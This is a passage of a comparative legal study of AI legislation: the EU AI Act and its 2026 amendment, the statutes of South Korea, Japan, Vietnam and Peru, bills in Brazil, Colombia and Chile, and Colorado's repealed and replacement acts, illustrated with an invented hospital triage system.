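Courts could punish lawyers for filing invented cases because professional rules already forbade misleading a judge. But outside regulated products such as medical devices, no earlier rule required developers to assess an AI system's risks before selling it, so legislatures have had to write one. The European Union wrote the first to cover all sectors, in its AI Act of 2024. South Korea and Japan passed general AI statutes within a year, and Vietnam followed in December 2025. South Korea and Japan both have private law based on the German model, so comparing them is useful for testing the effect of legal family.

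### A product safety law for software

Since 1985 the EU has regulated toys, machinery and many other goods by setting general safety requirements in legislation and leaving the technical details to private standards bodies. The law presumes that a manufacturer who follows those standards meets the requirements. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it in every member state. The AI Act applies this method to AI systems.

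The Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide, describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses are legal but carry most of the Act's duties. The third level mainly requires transparency, for example telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is largely unregulated.

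A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because it is used in one of eight listed areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services.

The invented hospital system that ranks emergency patients is high-risk because the Act's list includes emergency triage. Its supplier, the "provider", must manage risks, keep technical records, build in human oversight and make the system appropriately accurate. The training and test data must represent the people on whom the hospital will use the system, so the data for a system used on patients of all ages would have to include children. For most of the listed uses, providers check their own compliance without an outside inspector. The hospital, as the "deployer",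 must follow the supplier's instructions, have trained staff oversee the system and keep its logs. A public hospital must also assess the effects on patients' fundamental rights before first using the system. The Act therefore codifies the duty that an Australian court, in the invented case, had to derive from negligence.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fit this method less well because they have no single use. Lawmakers added a separate chapter for them during the negotiations. Developers must document each model, give information to companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect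 it against theft.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The method depends on technical standards, which are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and points developers to a voluntary code of practice. Companies that follow the code are not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

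The missing standards were one reason for an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it also added prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The main dates are now:

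- 2 February 2025: the first eight prohibitions
- 2 August 2025: duties on developers of general-purpose models
- 2 August 2026: most other rules, including transparency duties and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models
- 2 December 2026: a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and a duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August 2026
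- 2 December 2027: high-risk systems in the eight listed areas (originally 2 August 2026)
- 2 August 2028: high-risk systems in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027)

A country that copied the AI Act's high-risk chapter in 2025 would have adopted duties that the EU then postponed by 12 to 16 months. The transplant effect usually concerns a recipient country that lacks the institutions a borrowed law depends on, but in this case the EU did not have them ready either.

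### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as part of an international turn towards risk-based regulation, following the EU Act and Colorado's. The table compares the Korean act's main duties with the matching EU articles and draws mostly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025).

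| | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated uses | "High-impact" AI: ten listed areas, plus any the president adds by decree (art. 2) | "High-risk" AI: products that need outside safety checks, plus eight listed areas (art. 6) |
| Duties for those uses | Risk plan, plan to explain results, user protection, human oversight, records (art. 34) | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity (arts 9–15) |
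| Most capable models | Risk management and reports to the ministry, from 10²⁶ operations (art. 32) | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, normally from 10²⁵ operations (arts 51 and 55) |
| Foreign companies | Domestic representative, if the company is large enough (art. 36) | Representative for high-risk systems and most general-purpose models, whatever the company's size (arts 22 and 54) |
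| Maximum fine | 30 million won, about $20,000 (art. 43) | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (art. 99) |

The two laws regulate many of the same uses, including hiring, lending, school assessment, medical devices and energy supply, but the duties are lighter in Korea. The Korean act bans no use of AI and does not require good training data. The hospital's supplier would need a plan for managing risks, but no article specifically requires it to test the system on children. The supplier also would not have to prove compliance before selling. A developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations has systemic-risk duties in the EU but no equivalent safety duties in Korea.

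The rule on foreign companies applies only to large ones. According to the US International Trade Administration, a company may need a representative if it had total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day. ITIF, an American think tank that favours lighter technology regulation, recommends in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that Korea drop the revenue and user thresholds and replace the paperwork for high-impact AI with measurable performance targets.

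The statutes differ most in their fines. A company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion that breaks the EU's high-risk rules risks a fine of up to €30 million, more than a thousand times the Korean maximum. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists the only three violations that carry fines in Korea: failing to tell users that a service relies on AI, failing to appoint a required representative, and disobeying an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT. A supplier that never wrote a risk plan would therefore be fined only if the ministry ordered it to write one and it refused.

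No company is known to have paid a fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act. The ministry promised a guidance period of at least one year before imposing any, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*, and set up a help desk. By September 2026 the desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Companies were still unsure how to label AI-generated content and which systems counted as high-impact, even though the ministry had issued detailed guidelines. The guidance period ends in January 2027. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, has asked for an extension because some detailed criteria are still unsettled, and smaller companies and startups say they are not ready (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*).

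South Korea's act is as much an industrial policy as a safety law. The headings of the amended text, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), show 17 articles on developing the technology and the industry, including data centres, startups and training data, and six on the duties of businesses. The Asia Business Daily reports that public bodies must give priority to AI products when they buy goods and services, and that officials are not liable for resulting losses unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

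Commentators disagree about whether South Korea's AI law copies the EU Act. *Korea's New AI Law*, published by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that supports free trade, argues that it does not, because it combines promotion with regulation and mostly sets broad principles. An analysis from Taiwan's NYCU finds articles similar to those in both the EU Act and Canada's Bill C-27, which lapsed in 2025. Like the Korean law, the Canadian bill used the term "high-impact". If Korean drafters took the term from the bill, a country with German-style codes borrowed a central category from a mostly common law country. The Korean definition of an AI system resembles the EU's, but both are close to an earlier OECD definition, so the similarity does not prove that Korea copied the EU.

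### Japan's act without penalties

Japan's parliament approved its AI act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in effect by 1 September. The English translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), has 28 articles, none of which contains a penalty. The act has no risk categories, banned uses or threshold for powerful models. Most provisions set out what the government must do. The prime minister chairs a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, which drafts a national AI plan.

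Businesses have one firm duty under Japan's act. Article 7 requires them to cooperate with measures that national and local governments take under it. Under article 13, the government must write guidelines that follow international norms. Under article 16, it must study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the businesses involved guidance and advice. If the hospital's system were used in Japan and ranked a sick child too low, officials could investigate and advise the supplier to test it on children. The supplier could decline without breaking a specific rule, unless medical device law or another statute applied. The parents would have to sue under the ordinary law on fault or defective products.

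Officials in Japan have long used such requests, known as administrative guidance, in many industries. A general 1993 statute makes compliance voluntary and forbids officials to punish a business for refusing. Businesses often comply anyway, since the same ministry may decide on their next licence or subsidy. The act gives this practice a legal basis for AI. Guidance cannot work as well on a foreign developer that needs nothing from a Japanese ministry, although Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that the act is expected to apply to foreign companies.

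The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* gives the government's reasons: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, many citizens were worried about it, and the new act would work alongside existing laws. The stated aim was for Japan to become "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". In early 2024, however, the government had signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*. Japan's legal family did not change between 2024 and 2025, so it cannot explain the change of course.

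The act requires the government to review it in light of international trends and take further measures if necessary.

### Vietnam's closer copy

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that Vietnam took many of the law's concepts from the EU Act. The government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), supports this. Providers must place each system in one of three risk levels and notify the ministry of any system in the upper two. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use, which for some must come from an outside body. The law bans AI that manipulates people or exploits vulnerable groups in ways that cause harm, much as the EU Act does.

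Vietnam copied selectively. It also bans AI-generated falsehoods that could seriously harm national security, and requires important applications in essential sectors to run on national infrastructure. Its chapter on risk has no separate level for powerful general-purpose models. In translation, the law's definition of artificial intelligence, which lists learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and language understanding, nearly matches the one in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English version of the Korean act. Vietnam may therefore have borrowed from South Korea as well as the EU.

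Under the Vietnamese law, the hospital's supplier would have to manage the quality of its training and test data "within technical capacity", a qualification that a company could use to excuse not testing on children. Existing systems have 12 to 18 months to comply, according to LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That period ends in 2027, before the EU's high-risk duties begin. Much still depends on government decrees and on a list of high-risk systems that the prime minister must issue.

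### Explanations other than legal family

The private law of Japan and Korea belongs to the same branch of the civil law, but Korea imposed binding duties for AI and Japan did not. Vietnam, whose law mixes French colonial and Soviet influences, moved closest to the EU. Japan's approach resembles that of Britain and Singapore, two common law countries that have also relied mainly on guidance. This goes against the prediction, drawn from the work of La Porta and his co-authors, that civil law countries will require precautions in advance. It fits Bradford and colleagues' finding on antitrust law, another young regulatory field. Three countries are too few to isolate a cause, but they can weaken some explanations.

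Trade ties may have led South Korea, Japan and Vietnam to study the EU Act without determining what each took from it. All three have free trade agreements with the EU, which have applied since 2011 for South Korea, 2019 for Japan and 2020 for Vietnam. Exporters benefit when two markets have similar rules, but Korean companies that sell AI in Europe must follow the EU Act whatever Korean law requires, so copying it at home would save them little. According to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026), Korean industry expects EU enforcement to matter mainly to companies that expand abroad.

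The strength of a country's AI industry is a better explanation, though an incomplete one. The mapping study of AI middle powers suggested that countries with weaker AI industries may regulate more ambitiously. Vietnam fits this pattern because its strictest duties will fall largely on foreign suppliers, but South Korea imposed more duties than Japan even though its AI industry is at least as strong.

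All three statutes promise support for infrastructure, data and skilled workers, so industrial policy does not distinguish the countries either. Vietnam combined this support with pre-market checks. Its science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, argued that the law would both open the way for development and manage its risks, according to Hạo Thiên in *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation*.

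Administrative guidance explains how Korea and Japan apply their AI laws better than it explains the content of those laws. Korea's act imposes binding duties, but its ministry spent the first year answering questions and issuing guidelines, much as a Japanese ministry would. In August 2026 the government added national ethics principles, which also have no legal force (Lee 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). Amazon's cloud division has praised the Korean approach as an example for other countries (심 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*), but the act can regulate the company, which therefore has an interest in guidance over fines. If the ministry starts fining companies in 2027, the two systems will differ in practice as well as in text.

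### The dispute over the Brussels effect

In an August 2022 GovAI forecast, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected companies to apply the EU's rules outside the EU when the European market was too large to leave and making separate versions would be costly. They thought this particularly likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets tend to be regional. They expected other legislatures to copy the EU because its rules seemed well made, because the EU promoted them, or because companies that already complied would want the same rules at home.

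They wrote before ChatGPT was released and before the EU added its chapter on general-purpose models. On legislation, they predicted only that other countries would adopt some rules inspired by the EU. Vietnam's law fits that prediction, and arguably Korea's does too. Neither law supports the stronger claim EU institutions made when they adopted the Act, that it could set a global standard.

Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, expected the act to have less influence than the EU's data protection law had. He distinguished friction, which includes a shortage of the legal and technical experts needed to apply such a complicated law, from resistance by companies that lobby against the rules and governments that want their own. Japan's act supports his view, and so does Vietnam's insistence on national infrastructure, although Vietnam borrowed much else from the EU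 act.

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarises a different, earlier objection by Almada and Anca Radu. They accepted that the Act might spread but argued that this could weaken the rights it is supposed to protect. Product safety law works by estimating how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. This method suits physical injuries from machinery better than discrimination, because many small disadvantages can add up to a serious wrong and no number adequately measures a loss of dignity. The provider usually makes the assessment, and the people affected have no part in it. In the EU, courts, data protection law and a charter of fundamental rights fill some of these gaps, but a country that copies only the AI Act does not get these protections with it.

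The argument is stronger for the Act's text than for any particular country, since most countries have constitutions and some have good data protection laws. A weak safeguard may also be better than none. Korea's act suggests that countries might instead borrow the risk categories but leave out much of the product safety system, in which case their laws may protect people less than the EU's does.

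Crum doubted that the Brussels effect was the right model. Earlier EU digital laws dealt with familiar problems such as privacy, whereas regulators do not yet know which AI risks matter most or which rules work. The Act is also largely procedural and leaves much open. He therefore expected "experimentalist governance", in which countries try different rules, watch each other and copy selectively, with no central rule-setter. The 2026 amendment fits this account, since the EU revised its own rules after two years of difficulty, and so does Vietnam's mixture of sources. But the account is hard to test, because almost any pattern short of complete copying or complete isolation would fit it.

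Few countries had copied the Act closely when Anda Bologa surveyed them for the American think tank CEPA. Apart from Peru, she found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025. Vietnam has since adopted a similar law. Bologa attributed the low uptake to the Act's complexity and to the cost of complying before a product earns anything. She also noted that a disaster involving AI could quickly make a ready-made law attractive. Most of the other countries that might follow the Act are in Latin America.

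The Act may affect companies more than legislatures. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports research that found nearly half of the companies citing the Act in their governance disclosures had no legal obligation to follow it. Mentioning the Act is easy, however, and does not show that a company changed its products. The forecast concerned products, above all high-risk ones, whose providers do not have to comply until December 2027 at the earliest. The hospital's supplier will not have to decide until then whether to sell the version tested on children for Europe in Tokyo too.

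## Latin American bills modelled on the EU AI Act

If a shared legal family makes laws easy to copy, it should do so in Latin America, where Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Peru all have civil law systems. Colombia even took most of its civil code from Chile in the nineteenth century. Drafters in all four countries have drawn on the EU AI Act or its early versions, with very different results. Peru has rules in force, and Brazil's bill has passed one chamber of Congress. Colombia's bill is at an early stage, and Chile's government has proposed replacing an EU-style bill with a looser one.

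### Brazil's long revision

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed a short bill of general AI principles in 2021. The Senate wanted something more detailed and appointed 18 jurists, chaired by a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, to write it. They delivered their draft in December 2022, while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, and the Senate's president introduced it as Bill 2338 in May 2023. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024.

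The jurists adopted the EU's basic structure, which bans some practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and sets extra duties for listed high-risk uses. They added a chapter of rights for people affected by AI systems, which the EU proposal lacked. A person could ask for an explanation of a decision, contest it and have a human review it. Brazil's data protection law of 2018 already let people request a review of automated decisions, but a presidential veto in 2019 had removed the requirement that a human carry it out.

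The draft would also have made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable for harm, and courts would have presumed them at fault when other systems caused harm. The European Parliament had recommended almost the same scheme in 2020, but the EU never enacted it. Brazil's Senate dropped these rules and left liability to the existing consumer and civil codes, adding that judges should reverse the burden of proof when the victim would find it excessively hard to prove the case. Consumers lose little from this change because the consumer code already makes suppliers liable without fault.

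Senators made other changes that drew little on European law. Their text bans autonomous weapons. It would also make commercial developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on and pay for them, whereas the EU Act requires only a summary of training content and a policy on respecting copyright. Late in the negotiations, senators removed social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list. They also made the data protection authority the coordinator of a network of existing regulators. The maximum fine, 2 percent of a company's Brazilian revenue capped at 50 million reais (about $9 million), follows Brazil's data protection law and is far below the EU's. *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, which grouped Brazil with the EU, is based on the 2023 text, so it does not reflect these changes.

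The bill has been in the Chamber since early 2025. If deputies amend it, it returns to the Senate, so the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he would hold a vote only if the two houses agreed (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). In July 2026 Congress put the vote off until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026), and no vote is known to have followed. Copyright is also unresolved. At a Senate debate in August, experts and government representatives argued that the law should protect authors and journalism without holding back innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo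 e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026).

Some parts may advance separately. In June a committee on science and technology approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, which covers transparency, human review, data deletion and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Brazil's electoral court, which can issue regulations as well as decide cases, has already set some binding rules. In 2024 it banned deepfakes in campaigns and required labels on other AI-generated campaign material. Startupi describes the court's demands for the 2026 elections as immediate and severe.

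### Colombia's bill and its critics

Colombia's Bill 025 of 2026 would impose duties on developers, providers and deployers of AI systems, including risk assessments and human oversight, with sanctions for breaches. Members of the Historic Pact introduced it in the House of Representatives shortly before their party left office in August, so its prospects are uncertain.

Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, accepts that Colombia needs AI rules but calls the bill's approach "regulatory mimicry". The EU Act relies on national authorities with money and technical staff, but the bill does not make clear who in Colombia would do this work or with what resources. Arias Rivera is also concerned about companies that use AI they did not build. A small Colombian firm may run a foreign model without access to its training data, test results or internal safeguards.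 If the law requires the firm to assess or explain the model, the duty falls on the party least able to fulfil it, and the foreign developer may avoid responsibility.

This second objection depends on how Colombia divides the duties. The EU Act places most of them on providers, including foreign ones, and a Colombian statute could do the same. Colombia would find it harder than the EU to enforce those duties against foreign companies, because its market is smaller and easier to leave. But providers that sell high-risk systems in Europe will have to document them from December 2027. If Colombia's duties began after that date, a Colombian hospital could ask such a provider for documents that already exist.

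The lack of capacity is harder to answer. When the EU's preparations ran late, it could amend the Act and keep working. A Colombian ministry with few AI specialists would have less room for such a delay.

Colombia, however, has made one AI rule without copying a statute. In 2023 a judge in Cartagena consulted ChatGPT in a case about whether a health insurer had to pay for an autistic child's treatment. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and accepted the decision because the chatbot had not replaced the judge's own reasoning. It also set conditions for judges who use AI and told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which the council did that December. A court in a civil law country thus established a duty while the legislature was still considering bills.

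### What counts as high-risk

In all these texts, the definition of a high-risk system determines who has duties, and drafters seem to have borrowed it more directly than any other provision. The table compares the EU Act with the version that Brazil's Senate passed and with Colombia's bill as Arias Rivera describes it. The last row applies each definition to the invented hospital system that ranks emergency patients.

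| | EU AI Act | Brazil, Senate text | Colombia, Bill 025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the list is | In the Act: eight areas, plus products that need outside safety checks | In the bill: about a dozen uses | Categories and general criteria in the bill, list of uses left to the national AI authority |
| Main limit | Excludes listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those doing a narrow procedural task | Several uses count only if the risk is relevant or the system decisively influences the outcome | General criteria in article 5 |
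| Who can change the list | The Commission, within the eight areas, unless the Parliament or the member states object | The regulators, using criteria in the bill | The science ministry, by reasoned decision after public consultation |
| Hospital system | High-risk: emergency triage is listed | Probably high-risk: medical priorities and diagnostic aids are listed | Depends on the ministry's list |

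Brazil's bill has no equivalent of the EU AI Act's product category, which depends on decades of EU product safety law. Its drafters instead listed autonomous vehicles and medical uses by name. This was sensible, because a literal copy would have referred to laws that Brazil does not have.

Colombia's bill leaves much more to the executive. Arias Rivera objects that classification can determine which duties apply to a system and even whether anyone may use it, so the statute should set clear criteria and courts should be able to review the result. The science ministry could also issue binding recommendations on a system's level of risk, although other authorities would decide on any final intervention. The European Commission can change the EU list too, but only for uses that are at least as dangerous as those already on it. The Colombian list would be quicker to update, but it would also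 be easier for a new government to empty without going to Congress.

### Peru's rules in force

Peru is the only one of the four with a general AI law in force. Its Congress passed Law 31814 in July 2023, a year before the EU adopted its Act. The law is short and mainly promotes the use of AI, though it mentions risk-based standards as a principle. A government decree of September 2025 added the detailed rules and took effect in January 2026. It bans some uses, such as deceptively manipulating people's decisions, and classes others as high-risk, including uses in hiring, education and credit. The duties phase in by sector over several years, starting with fields such as health, education and finance.

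The decree sets no fines of its own. A secretariat for digital government in the prime minister's office oversees it, but other authorities, such as those for consumer protection and personal data, must use their own powers to punish a company. No enforcement action under the law or the decree is publicly known. This is weak evidence of failure, because few duties on private companies apply yet. Even when they do, the supplier of the hospital's system would face a penalty only if its failure to test on children also broke another law.

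Peru's approach was fast because Congress did not have to agree on the details, but this also means the next government could rewrite most of the rules by decree.

### Chile's change of model

President Gabriel Boric's government introduced an AI bill in Chile in 2024. The Chamber of Deputies passed it and sent it to the Senate. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* describes a text close to the EU's, with four risk levels and bans on social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public places. Systems used in education, employment, health and public order would be subject to stricter rules. The maximum fine would be 20,000 monthly tax units, about $1.4 million.

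President José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in March 2026, rejected this model. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill incongruous and criticised its focus on risk prevention and prohibitions, and the government looked instead to the United States and Singapore (T13, *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley*, 2026). In October Lincolao was preparing a more flexible text with no risk categories (Cooperativa, *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA*, 2026). Experts interviewed by Corvalán warned that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected (*Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*, 2026).

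Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported that others in the government, including the finance ministry and the president's advisers, also objected to the minister's draft, which would have let technology companies deduct the full cost of their investments at once. The Senate's science committee waited for the new text, then unanimously approved the old bill in principle without it and set a preliminary deadline of 4 December for amendments.

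The government filed its replacement on that day. According to *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026), the new text allows the development and use of AI without prior authorisation, focuses on the state's role and leaves penalties to existing laws. Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works remain open for debate. The change on authorisation may be smaller than it sounds, since Boric's bill already relied on companies assessing their own systems. Removing the risk levels and the separate fines matters more. The Senate has yet to choose between the two texts.

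Chile's change of course also leaves one fewer country following the EU. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf had used Chile as an example of legislatures emulating the Act. Chile's civil law tradition did not stop its government from looking to the United States and Singapore, both common law countries, for a model.

### Three arguments for borrowing

Borrowing from the EU AI Act gives a legislature a finished draft. The EU publishes its laws in Spanish and Portuguese, so a drafter in Bogotá or Brasília can work from an official text. This helps explain why EU-style bills appeared so quickly across the region, and the advantage comes from language at least as much as from legal family. A ready draft helps much less with passing a bill. Brazil has spent four years revising its text since the jurists delivered it, and Chile's government abandoned its model after an election.

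Supporters also argue that similar rules make it easier to sell in Europe, but Chilean exporters, like Korean ones, must follow the EU Act whatever their own country's law requires. The EU can reward similar data protection laws by declaring a country's protection adequate and letting personal data flow there freely, as it did for Argentina in 2003 and Uruguay in 2012. The AI Act has no such mechanism, so a company from a country with an identical statute must still complete the EU's checks.

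Data protection law itself provides a better argument. Lawyers and officials across the region are already familiar with rights to information and correction. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority used a law modelled on Europe's to order Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, with a daily fine for noncompliance. It lifted the order in August after Meta agreed to changes. Brazil's AI bill extends rights that people can already claim and gives the same authority the coordinating role, while Colombia's bill gives the central role to a science ministry.

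### What the transplant effect predicts

Berkowitz and colleagues' classification implies that Chile would benefit more from an EU-style law than the other three countries, but Chile may never enact one. Peru's law is the only one old enough to assess, so it is too early to test the prediction on these four countries.

The conditions behind the classification, adaptation and familiarity, are more useful than the classification itself. Brazil was an unreceptive country in the nineteenth century, but it has adapted the EU text extensively and its officials already apply a related law. These conditions suggest that Bill 2338, if Congress passes it, should work better than a close copy would. Adapting the text has taken time, however, and AI companies in Brazil still have no general statute to follow. Colombia is closer to the case the theory warns about, and Arias Rivera in effect makes the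 same prediction about Bill 025, though the bill could still change in Congress.

Berkowitz and colleagues advise borrowing from a country with a similar legal heritage, but that advice helps less here. All four countries did so, since most EU members have civil law systems, and their main obstacles were a shortage of trained regulators, disagreements between legislative chambers and changes of government, rather than unfamiliar legal concepts. A Peruvian judge would have little trouble understanding the decree's list of high-risk uses, but no case about those uses can reach a judge until somebody has the power and the staff to bring it.

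## AI safety statutes in Colorado, California and New York

Colorado's governor signed an AI statute on 17 May 2024 with categories much like those in the EU's AI Act, four days before the EU's member states gave that act final approval. California and New York passed statutes on the most capable models in 2025. All three states have common law systems and passed laws requiring precautions in advance, although the theory of La Porta and his co-authors predicts that common law jurisdictions will leave more to lawsuits. However, Colorado repealed its act before it took effect, and New York cut its statute back to resemble California's.

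### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator behind the bill, worked on it with Connecticut senator James Maroney. They wanted identical bills that other states or the federal government could use as a framework, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Connecticut's governor said he would veto his state's version, so Colorado went ahead alone.

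The Colorado act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. Like the EU Act, it divided duties between the developer that builds a system and the deployer that uses it. Unlike the EU Act, it dealt only with algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects people based on traits such as race, disability or age. Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

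Reasonable care, the standard of negligence law, is the care a sensible person would take in the same situation. The American judge Learned Hand expressed it as a formula in 1947. A person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose testing the invented hospital triage system on children would cost $50,000, and skipping the test leaves a 1 in 100 chance of errors causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so a careful supplier would run the test. Courts rarely have such precise figures, and they also consider what other companies do.

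Such a flexible standard makes it hard for a company to know in advance how much care is enough. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024) addressed this with a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts unless the other side disproves it. A court would presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it ran a risk management programme, assessed each system's impact every year, told people about the system and let them appeal against its decisions. The programme had to be reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute, or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The attorney general could still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the company had ignored complaints.

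Under a separate defence, a company escaped liability if it found its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, fixed it, and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The EU AI Act also rewards companies that follow technical standards, but the EU had to commission most of its standards, whereas Colorado relied on existing frameworks.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and individuals could not sue over violations. State privacy laws commonly take the same approach, which protects companies from class actions over terms that no court has yet interpreted. But courts define a standard like reasonable care by deciding many cases. A single public enforcer with a small budget would have brought few cases, so companies might have waited years to learn what the standard required.

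### Repeal before the start date

Governor Jared Polis signed the act "with reservations" because he worried about its effect on the technology industry. Less than a month later, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser published a joint letter promising to revise it (State of Colorado (2024)). They wanted a narrower definition of AI, lighter duties for small companies that only use other people's software, and investigations by the attorney general "after the fact" instead of disclosure in advance. The last change would have brought the act closer to the traditional common law approach. Weiser's own office had testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

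In August 2025 Colorado's legislature delayed the state's AI act from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. On 24 April 2026 the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to LawFuel (2026). The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because its definition of discrimination excluded systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. On 27 April a judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request.

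The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The bill followed recommendations from a task force the governor had convened. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concern about overregulation, and lists the federal campaign against state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own Act among the signs of that concern. If that is right, the EU influenced Colorado's retreat as well as the design of its first act.

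The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no duty of reasonable care and no impact assessments. Its main duties concern notice and records:

- Developers must describe a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations to the companies that use it.
- Deployers must tell people in advance that an automated system will influence an important decision about them.
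- After an unfavourable decision, deployers have 30 days to explain the system's role, and people can ask to correct their data and have a human reconsider the case.

The law requires the human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half the time of one additional full-time employee.

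The hospital in the invented case would have almost no duties under the new act. Healthcare providers subject to federal health privacy law, and their suppliers, are exempt from most of it. The hospital would have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, but nobody would have to test the triage system on children.

The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. Weiser's office published draft rules in August and took comments until 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft rules also cover a separate new chatbot statute, which requires operators to estimate users' ages and have procedures for conversations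 about suicide.

### California's second attempt

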